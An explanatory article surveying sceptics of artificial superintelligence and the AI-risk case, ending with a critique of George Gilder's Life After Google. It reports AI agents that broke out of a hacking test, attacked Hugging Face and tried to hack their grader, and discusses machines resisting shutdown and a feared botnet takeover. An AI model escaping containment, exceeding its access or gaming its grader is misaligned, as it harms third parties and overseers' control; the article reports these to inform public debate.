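# Sceptics of the feasibility of artificial superintelligence, with George Gilder's Life After Google as a case

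## What superintelligence means and what its sceptics deny

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all mental work, from proving theorems to running a company. Some researchers, known in this debate as AI-risk proponents, argue that it is feasible, perhaps within a few years, and that it could end in catastrophe. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is feasible, or that it is near.

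The sceptics have no common position. A writer who thinks that mathematics rules out machine minds and an engineer who thinks the field needs another forty years of work agree that superintelligence will not exist next year, but they may agree on little else. Evidence that would refute one of them may not count against the other.

### Basic terms

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A chess program that would beat the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it cannot read a lease or plan a wedding. The definition concerns only what a system can do, and Bostrom left open whether it would be conscious.

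He also described several forms a superintelligence might take: a mind much like a human's but far faster, a very large number of lesser minds that together outdo any existing organisation, or a mind qualitatively better than a person's, roughly as a person's is better than a chimpanzee's. Many readers will find the fast version easier to imagine than the qualitatively better one, and some sceptical arguments work against only one of them.

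Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, much like a capable new colleague who can do the accounts this month, draft contracts the next and learn Portuguese when the firm opens an office in Lisbon. Definitions vary. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, describes AGI as the level at which machines outperform humans on most tasks, which is closer to Bostrom's superintelligence. Two people can therefore agree on what the machines do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

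A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, rather than on rules written by hand. Developers train it to predict text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word, and then usually train it further by trial and reward. Scaling means improving such models by using more computation, data and parameters while keeping the same basic method.

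An intelligence explosion is runaway improvement that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. The process resembles a workshop in which each lathe cuts the parts for a more accurate one. Whether improvement runs away depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, so any number of them fits inside two years, until some physical limit intervenes. If each round takes as long as the last, because the easy discoveries have gone, progress continues without an explosion. Writers on the subject also use the term "recursive self-improvement", which The Indian Express reserves for the extreme case of a system that designs its own successor with no human help.

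### Four denials

The strongest denial, the impossibility claim, is that no machine could ever be superintelligent, whatever the method. The technology writer George Gilder makes this claim in *Life After Google* (2018), arguing that results of Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon prove machine minds impossible. The quality of current machines has little bearing on this claim. If the proof is sound, machines will never become superintelligent however steadily they improve on tests, and the mistakes of present chatbots cannot fix a flaw in it.

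Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that "superintelligence" describes anything attainable. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A dog follows a scent better than its owner and a pocket calculator divides faster, but nobody can rank the three on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly expects machines to beat people at many particular tasks, so another such victory wouldn't count against his view, though a single system that outperformed people at nearly everything would.

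The next denial concerns present methods. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he does not expect large language models to do it. *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence* (Ephektikoi, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that credits AI programs with assistance, summarises his view as being that a model that only predicts words will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that researchers should build systems that learn how the world works. This summary concerns models trained only to predict words, but developers now add a good deal of training by trial and reward, so a sceptic of present methods has to decide whether that counts as the same method or a new one.

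The last sceptical position is that superintelligence will not arrive soon. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends this position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He accepts that AI is progressing rapidly, and he sees nothing in human ability that a machine could not in principle reproduce. But he thinks it likely enough that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the effect on society more gradual than proponents expect. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an example of the kind of forecast he doubts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Williams concedes that he knows of no knockdown argument against such forecasts.

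LeCun and Williams both accept that superintelligence is possible, but think it is further off or will require different methods. Someone can hold one of these views without the other. A person who agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end could still expect superintelligence within a decade if she thought the replacement was close. Someone else could think that present methods will produce it, but only after fifty years of slow work.

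Gilder's claim is the only one of the four that implies the other three. If no machine can be superintelligent, then language models will not be, and certainly not soon. But a critic who shows that language models can never stop making errors still needs a further argument to reach a conclusion about machines in general. Arguments in this field often skip that step, or mix in points that bear on other questions. Ephektikoi bases its case against language models on four points: they make errors that no one can remove, they learn from writing that contradicts itself, there is no reason to think them conscious, and people come to harm by giving them control of real systems. The first two points bear on whether a language model could become superintelligent. Consciousness does not, on Bostrom's definition, and neither does harm, which is if anything a reason for worry.

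### Doubting that it will come and doubting that it is dangerous

The claim that superintelligence would be safe is separate from all four denials. It is a prediction about what such a system would do, and a person can accept or reject it whatever they think about feasibility.

Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks sceptics like him must allow that its proponents might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. He also thinks the direction of AI development is hugely important even if the proponents are wrong about its speed.

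The inventor Ray Kurzweil shows the opposite combination, belief in superintelligence with optimism about it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and go far beyond it by 2045. He wrote about the dangers at some length, but still expected the result to be good for people, who would merge with the technology. Others who expect superintelligence are more conditional in their optimism. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, announced in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he believes a good future is possible but thinks it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

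Many critics argue about the two questions together. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast of April 2025 in which a superintelligent system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. One of its coauthors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker has expressed scepticism about such scenarios since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The scenario requires a machine that is both superintelligent and inclined to kill people, so an objection to either condition is enough to reject it. A reader whom Pinker persuades to doubt the extermination has therefore learned little about whether the superintelligent system could exist.

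### The idea and the doubts, from 1843 to 2022

The doubt is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She thought it might one day compose music, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

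In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it too vague to be worth discussing. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, including Lovelace's and one based on Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas developed the Gödel objection into a full argument against machine minds, and Gilder's book continues that line of argument.

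Up to this point the dispute was about whether a machine could think at all. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

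In the same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation. He argued that much of human skill does not work through explicit rules and symbols, which the AI methods of the day relied on. His case looked stronger after 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British research council a damning account of the field's results and funding in Britain shrank. It is unclear how much of Dreyfus's argument applies to neural networks, which learn from examples rather than explicit rules.

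The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put a date on Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Bostrom's 2014 book made superintelligence, until then mostly a concern of futurists and novelists, a subject for academic philosophy and soon for newspapers. He argued that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The best-known reply at the time was that this danger was too far off to work on. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation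 on Mars.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people had talked to a large language model. Sceptics and proponents of superintelligence have both since cited it in arguments that had relied on imagined machines. The sceptics mostly list what it gets wrong.

### The question in late 2026

Two events of November 2026 have made the argument more pressing. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann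 Hypothesis* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics; the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The result falls well short of Bostrom's definition, because it covers a single domain in which a machine can check the answers, but it makes it harder to argue that present methods will soon reach their limits. Earlier in the month, on the 5th, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes some 80% of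 the current acceleration to AI assistance. That looks like the start of the loop Good described. But the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot easily check it, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

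## The case that AI-risk proponents make

AI-risk proponents argue that people can build a superintelligence and that it would probably be dangerous. Their case is much older than the results of November 2026, and most of it does not depend on those results.

### From brains to machines

Proponents put the argument for feasibility in various ways, but it usually runs through these steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
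2. People can, in principle, build another physical system that does what the brain does.
3. Nothing known makes the human level a ceiling.
4. Machines have advantages over brains in speed, copying and memory.
5. So people can build a system well above the human level.

Biology provides good evidence that the brain is physical. Every organ studied so far consists of parts that obey physical laws, and a stroke or a glass of wine changes how a person thinks. But most proponents assume materialism, the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes, and spend little time arguing for it. A reader who believes that an immaterial soul does some of the thinking will reject the argument at step 1.

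Step 2 depends heavily on the words "in principle", since a star is also a physical system and nobody can build one. Proponents usually answer that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it too, and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out this argument in *The Singularity* and notes that it could fail if, for example, evolution needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. He still thinks the argument has force, but adds that the long record of failed optimism in AI should make people cautious.

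Proponents argue that intelligence could exceed that of a clever human because no known law would prevent it. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, he thinks nobody knows how intelligent biological or artificial minds could become, but is confident that artificial minds could go much further.

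His confidence comes largely from hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from the book with the figures. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light in an optical link can travel at 300 million metres a second. For any two parts of a brain to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, the brain has to fit into about a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic system under the same constraint could be the size of a dwarf planet. People can also hold only four or five items in working memory, and there is no obvious reason to limit a machine to so few.

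An AI doesn't think ten million times faster than a person just because its processor's clock is ten million times faster than a neuron. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post, explains that one tick of the clock in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, is too short for any useful computation. On one widely used chip, fetching a number from the fastest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next cache 200 to 350. Bostrom conceded that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of the computers of 2014, because so many neurons work at the same time.

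The argument doesn't need the factor of ten million, because copying might be enough. A hospital has to train each surgeon separately, but a company that trains one excellent model can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Bostrom imagines a billion copies pooling everything that each had learned in the past hour. But copying multiplies whatever ability a system already has, and a million copies of a program that can't run a research project do not obviously add up to one that can. Sceptics who doubt that machines will reach the human level at all therefore have little reason to change their minds because of figures about speed and copying.

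### Chalmers's premises and where sceptics reject them

Chalmers also gives a more exact argument, which adds a rough timetable. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what others call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises, slightly reworded, are:

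1. People will build AI before long.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he notes that some proponents expect the last step to take days. He adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a general loss of interest or an effective ban would count as a defeater, but a lack of the ability itself would not. If it did, the argument would amount to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

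Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI by appealing to evolution and to brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine that people will one day be able to simulate, then at least one route to AI exists. He does not claim that emulation will be the first route to succeed.

The move from AI to AI+ requires a method that people can extend. Chalmers observes that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a perfect copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Developers have since improved language models in roughly this way, but that does not show that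 the method will take them past the best humans in every field.

Chalmers supports the last premise with Good's argument that better machines will design better machines. The argument works only if gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this the crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack, because a gain of 10% might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. He defends it partly with the historical example of Turing, who designed a computer even though the gap in ability between him and an average person was small on any cosmic scale. The example is suggestive, but a comparison between two humans is weak evidence about machines several generations beyond either.

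Sceptics disagree with different parts of Chalmers's argument. Gilder, like Lucas before him, has to reject the premise that there will be AI. Chalmers replies to Lucas that the argument does not require the machine to be a conventional computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but those processes would still be physical, so engineers could try to build devices that use them. A proof about computer programs is therefore not enough to show that AI is impossible.

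Chalmers's argument would fail if some non-physical process affected what people do and no machine could reproduce its effects. He takes this possibility more seriously than most proponents because he has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, the view that consciousness is not purely physical. He sees little evidence that consciousness does anything in the brain that a machine couldn't reproduce, but he does not think the matter is entirely settled. His argument allows consciousness to be non-physical, provided that a machine can reproduce whatever it contributes to behaviour. The philosopher John Searle's objection that a simulated brain would still lack a mind does not affect the premises, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

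Kelly objects to an assumption behind all the premises, that the intelligence of different systems can be compared. Chalmers anticipated this and restated the argument without using the word "intelligence". If systems that are better at a single ability, such as programming, can create systems that are better still, that ability will grow rapidly, and so will any other ability that rises with it. He admits that how many others will rise is an open question, and he finds it easier to believe of scientific ability than of happiness. Part of Kelly's objection therefore stands, because he could accept an explosion in programming ability and still doubt that the same machine would be any good at making peace.

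Chalmers's argument supports the claim that superintelligence is feasible much better than the claim that it is near. LeCun can accept all of its premises, since none of them mentions language models. Williams's doubts about pace are also compatible with them, since Chalmers allows decades for each of the later steps. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years and put the chance of it before 2100 at over a half, which sounds sceptical by the standards of 2026.

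### From goals to danger

Nothing so far implies that a superintelligence would do harm. The best-known argument that it might is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines a claim about which goals a machine could have with a claim about what it would do to achieve them.

The claim about goals, called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complex goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

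Many people feel that a mind so intelligent would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom can answer with David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act without some desire, but his thesis does not depend on it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony on Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and planning is what would make a machine powerful. Chalmers also leans towards Hume, though he leaves room for Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might make machines kinder.

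Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. An agent will usually achieve more if it survives, keeps its present goals, and gains intelligence, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point about survival in *Human Compatible* (2019): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even a robot with no fear of death would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task.

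Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not limit how many resources a machine uses. A machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued. But he also lists conditions that weaken the thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has equally powerful rivals or lacks easy ways to gather resources. An agent may also choose to change its own goals, for instance so that others can trust its promises.

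The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and it leaves open how likely a machine is to have a dangerous goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that Bostrom seems to suppose a machine whose final goals are stable and overwhelming, which people's seldom are, and that he claims only that someone could program such a machine. Chalmers assumes that advanced systems will have goals and preferences, and admits that this may be a kind of anthropomorphism. He also considers machines that only answer questions or carry out set tasks, but expects that people will eventually build more autonomous ones.

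Russell and two other authors try to show that bad goals are likely, not just possible. Russell blames the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine does whatever best achieves it. People are poor at writing down everything they care about, so a powerful machine would pursue an incomplete version of their wishes, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so would be evidence that it had made a mistake.

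Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far less hopeful in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers do not write a modern system's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the resulting goals may match the developers' intentions only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, after which people invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue strange ends and kill everyone in the process. The analogy makes a mismatch plausible, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the mismatch would be, because developers can at least try to examine and correct a system partway through training, which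 evolution could not do.

An incident in July 2026 gave the argument some evidence from real systems. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI described the models as extremely focused on solving the test. They exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that they tried to hack the grader that scored them. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he notes that milder incidents have occurred at his own company.

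The agents' behaviour resembles Bostrom's account quite closely, since a narrow goal led them to seek access that nobody had asked them to get. Amodei also describes them as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. This fits Bostrom's argument that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy and more reason to protect its goal, though it fits badly with the popular idea that machines will cling to life. The case still falls well short of showing what a superintelligence would do, because OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests and the test rewarded breaking into software. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could within six to twelve months take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

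### What proponents ask for

Chalmers thought that even a small chance of superintelligence justified thinking hard about it. He also thought that if something did prevent an intelligence explosion, the obstacle would most likely be motivational, because people or the machines themselves might decide not to continue. Since late 2025 many proponents have campaigned for people to make some version of that decision, though they disagree about how far it should go.

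The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting that Gilder describes in his book. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

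In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement does not call for an immediate slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. The Decoder quotes one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, as saying that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

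Amodei's September essay goes further and says that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. It calls for independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with the rest of the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Newsletter writer Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to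 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

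Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and they disagree with Amodei mostly about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei had not explained why he thinks Anthropic can do so or how it would find out if it couldn't. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if every country joined it, and would like him to say so. He supports the embedded evaluators, but reports that the companies have given them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

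## George Gilder's argument in Life After Google

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American author and investor who has written about economics, the sexes and computing. *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of capitalism, made him a favourite of conservatives in the Reagan years. He advertises himself as the living author President Reagan quoted most, but the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, could trace that claim only to one sentence in a 2000 *New Yorker* article. In 1990 Gilder co-founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that a rational agent designed living things.

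Even Gerard, who describes his politics as roughly the opposite of Gilder's, thinks people should listen to Gilder about technology. The main reason is *Life After Television* (1990), which predicted that computer networks would displace broadcasting. Its 1994 edition added that the most common personal computer of the next decade would be a digital phone that could recognise speech and navigate streets. Other forecasts were less accurate. John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, recalls on his website Fourmilab that Gilder also expected computer networks to free people from unwanted advertisements.

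### What the book says about Google

Most of *Life After Google* is about business and computer networks. Its boldest forecast is that Google's whole way of working will be "swept away in our time". In his Econlib review, the economist Arnold Kling finds four complaints in the book. Google relies on statistical patterns in old data, which cannot produce anything new. It concentrates its computing in huge centres that will run short of power and bandwidth. Like other internet companies, it keeps personal data where thieves can steal millions of records at once. And it gives its products away, so it never learns from prices what its users value.

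Gilder visited one of the data centres, at The Dalles in Oregon, where a dam supplies cheap electricity and cold water. He compares such places to the abandoned aluminium plants beside similar rivers. He bases his timing on Bell's law, the engineer Gordon Bell's rule that cheaper processing brings a new computer architecture about every ten years. Gilder had hailed cloud computing, the use of large remote data centres, in *Wired* in 2006, and by 2018 he thought its ten years were over.

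Gilder expected blockchains to replace Google's centralized model of the internet. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers, so that no single owner can quietly change it. Gilder thought the technology would let people keep their own data, prove who they were with a secret digital key, and do business without going through a large company.

Gilder discusses AI in the book because he thinks Google has a mistaken theory of knowledge, in which enough data and computation will answer every question and eventually surpass the human mind. He likens the company's leaders to Karl Marx, who in Gilder's account believed that the industrial revolution had solved the problem of production for good. In a talk reported in Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2019), he called their vision of AI an "eschaton", a final thing. Gilder's forecast about blockchain is largely independent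 of his claim about machine minds. As Kling points out, if people have abilities that computers cannot copy, a blockchain will not supply them.

### The case against machine minds

Gilder spreads his argument over several chapters. He put it most compactly in August 2018, in an interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution (2018). In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Every logical system depends on propositions that it cannot prove. Gilder credits this to Gödel.
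2. A computer is a logical system, so it needs an "oracle" outside itself to program it. He credits this to Turing.
3. Information is surprise, as Shannon showed, and surprise is "the essence of human creativity".
4. Computers are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs, so they cannot create. A surprise from a machine is only a breakdown, and adding randomness takes information away.
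5. "Consciousness produces thinking", and thinking does not produce consciousness, so faster computation will never amount to a mind.
6. It is therefore impossible in principle for a machine to usurp the human mind.

The list contains separate arguments from dependence, surprise and consciousness. Any one of them would be enough to make Gilder's case if it worked.

Gilder's argument from dependence proves little by itself, even if he has read Gödel and Turing correctly, which Gerard denies. Turing's oracle was an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, while Gilder uses the word for whoever supplies the program. A machine that needs a programmer can still outdo the programmer, as chess programs do. A child also needs someone to teach her a language, and may grow up to write better than her teacher. Gilder's conclusion requires people to be free of the dependence that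 he says limits machines. But when Robinson suggested that no human system of thought can do without some reality outside itself, Gilder agreed, which would put people and computers in the same position.

The argument from surprise has a similar gap, whatever Shannon meant by information. Suppose that a composer's brain is a physical system that obeys fixed laws. Her next melody then follows from the state of her brain and what reaches it through her senses, just as a computer's output follows from its program and its input. By Gilder's reasoning, she could not create anything either. Randomness in her brain would not help, because he says that randomness subtracts information. He has to hold that her mind is more than a physical system, and he does, calling the opposite view "the materialist superstition" in the book.

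Gilder's shorter argument is that thinking requires consciousness and no machine can be conscious, so no machine can think. Gerard complains that Gilder assumes the second premise when he writes that a machine "by definition lacks consciousness". Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is about thought, whereas Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. To rule out superintelligence, Gilder needs to add that some intellectual work is impossible without consciousness. He accepts that a calculator outperforms the human mind at certain functions and that a machine can solve any "deterministic problem", including chess, so he would have to say which problems are not deterministic.

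All three arguments therefore depend on the premise that human minds do something no physical device could do. Without it, whatever the results of Gödel, Turing and Shannon show about computers might be equally true of brains. But those results are hardly needed once the premise is granted, because the conclusion follows directly from it.

Gilder also leaves it unclear how much he means to rule out. When Robinson suggested that, on his view, "It doesn't matter how smart they are", he said yes. That sounds like a claim that machines have no minds however well they perform, which is compatible with a mindless superintelligence that outperforms people at everything. In a *Forbes* interview of February 2018, which Mind Matters' *George Gilder* quotes, he said that a computer playing more games of Go in a minute than humanity has ever played shows only "the same intelligence", greatly speeded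 up. But Bostrom counts a mind like a person's but far faster as one form of superintelligence. To dismiss the danger as well, Gilder needs the stronger claim that machines could never perform at that level.

### The Asilomar meeting

Gilder devotes a chapter to people who disagree with him. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The book describes the participants as technologists who wanted to warn the world about a threat they themselves posed, and who saw mathematics as "essentially a doomsday machine". Gilder told Robinson that they "forgot Gödel". He described the meeting to *Forbes* as a kind of "intellectual nervous breakdown", financed by Elon Musk, at which "all the Google people" declared AI the biggest threat to human survival.

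Google was well represented. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, counted 150 participants, among them Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's chairman. Ray Kurzweil, who worked for Google, also attended. But the guests also included economists, lawyers and philosophers, and the Future of Life Institute opened the week with a two-day workshop where researchers presented work it had funded.

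The document they produced was calmer than Gilder suggests. It consists of 23 principles, many of which would suit a government white paper. The Future of Life Institute text asks, for example, that AI's prosperity be shared broadly, that humans choose whether to delegate decisions to machines, and that countries avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. One of the longer-term principles says that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves planning to match. None says that AI is the biggest threat to humanity or that superintelligence is on its way. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 other people signed. The AI researcher Toby Walsh called the principles "just a start", as quoted by Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*

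The principle that bears most directly on Gilder is the nineteenth, "Capability Caution". It says that, as there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Someone who thought superintelligence was a century away could have signed it, but Gilder could not, because he places an upper limit on what any machine will ever do. He would presumably reply that his limit is a theorem, not an assumption. If he had a proof comparable in strength to the case against perpetual-motion machines, the principle would be bad advice. A sceptic could also fairly complain that it does not warn against assuming that there are no limits.

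### The brain's 12 watts

Gilder also bases an argument on energy use. He told Robinson that when Garry Kasparov plays chess against a computer, Kasparov uses 12 to 14 watts and only his own mind, while "Big Blue" uses "essentially gigawatts" and draws on big cloud data centres. He evidently means Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997.

Gilder's figure for the brain is about right, though the usual estimate is nearer 20 watts. His figure for the machine is too high by a factor of at least ten thousand. The cloud did not yet exist, and Deep Blue filled two cabinets, which would probably have drawn some tens of kilowatts at most. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre then operating at about 946 megawatts. Deep Blue did use far more power than Kasparov,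 but later chess programs need very little. In 2009 one running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten.

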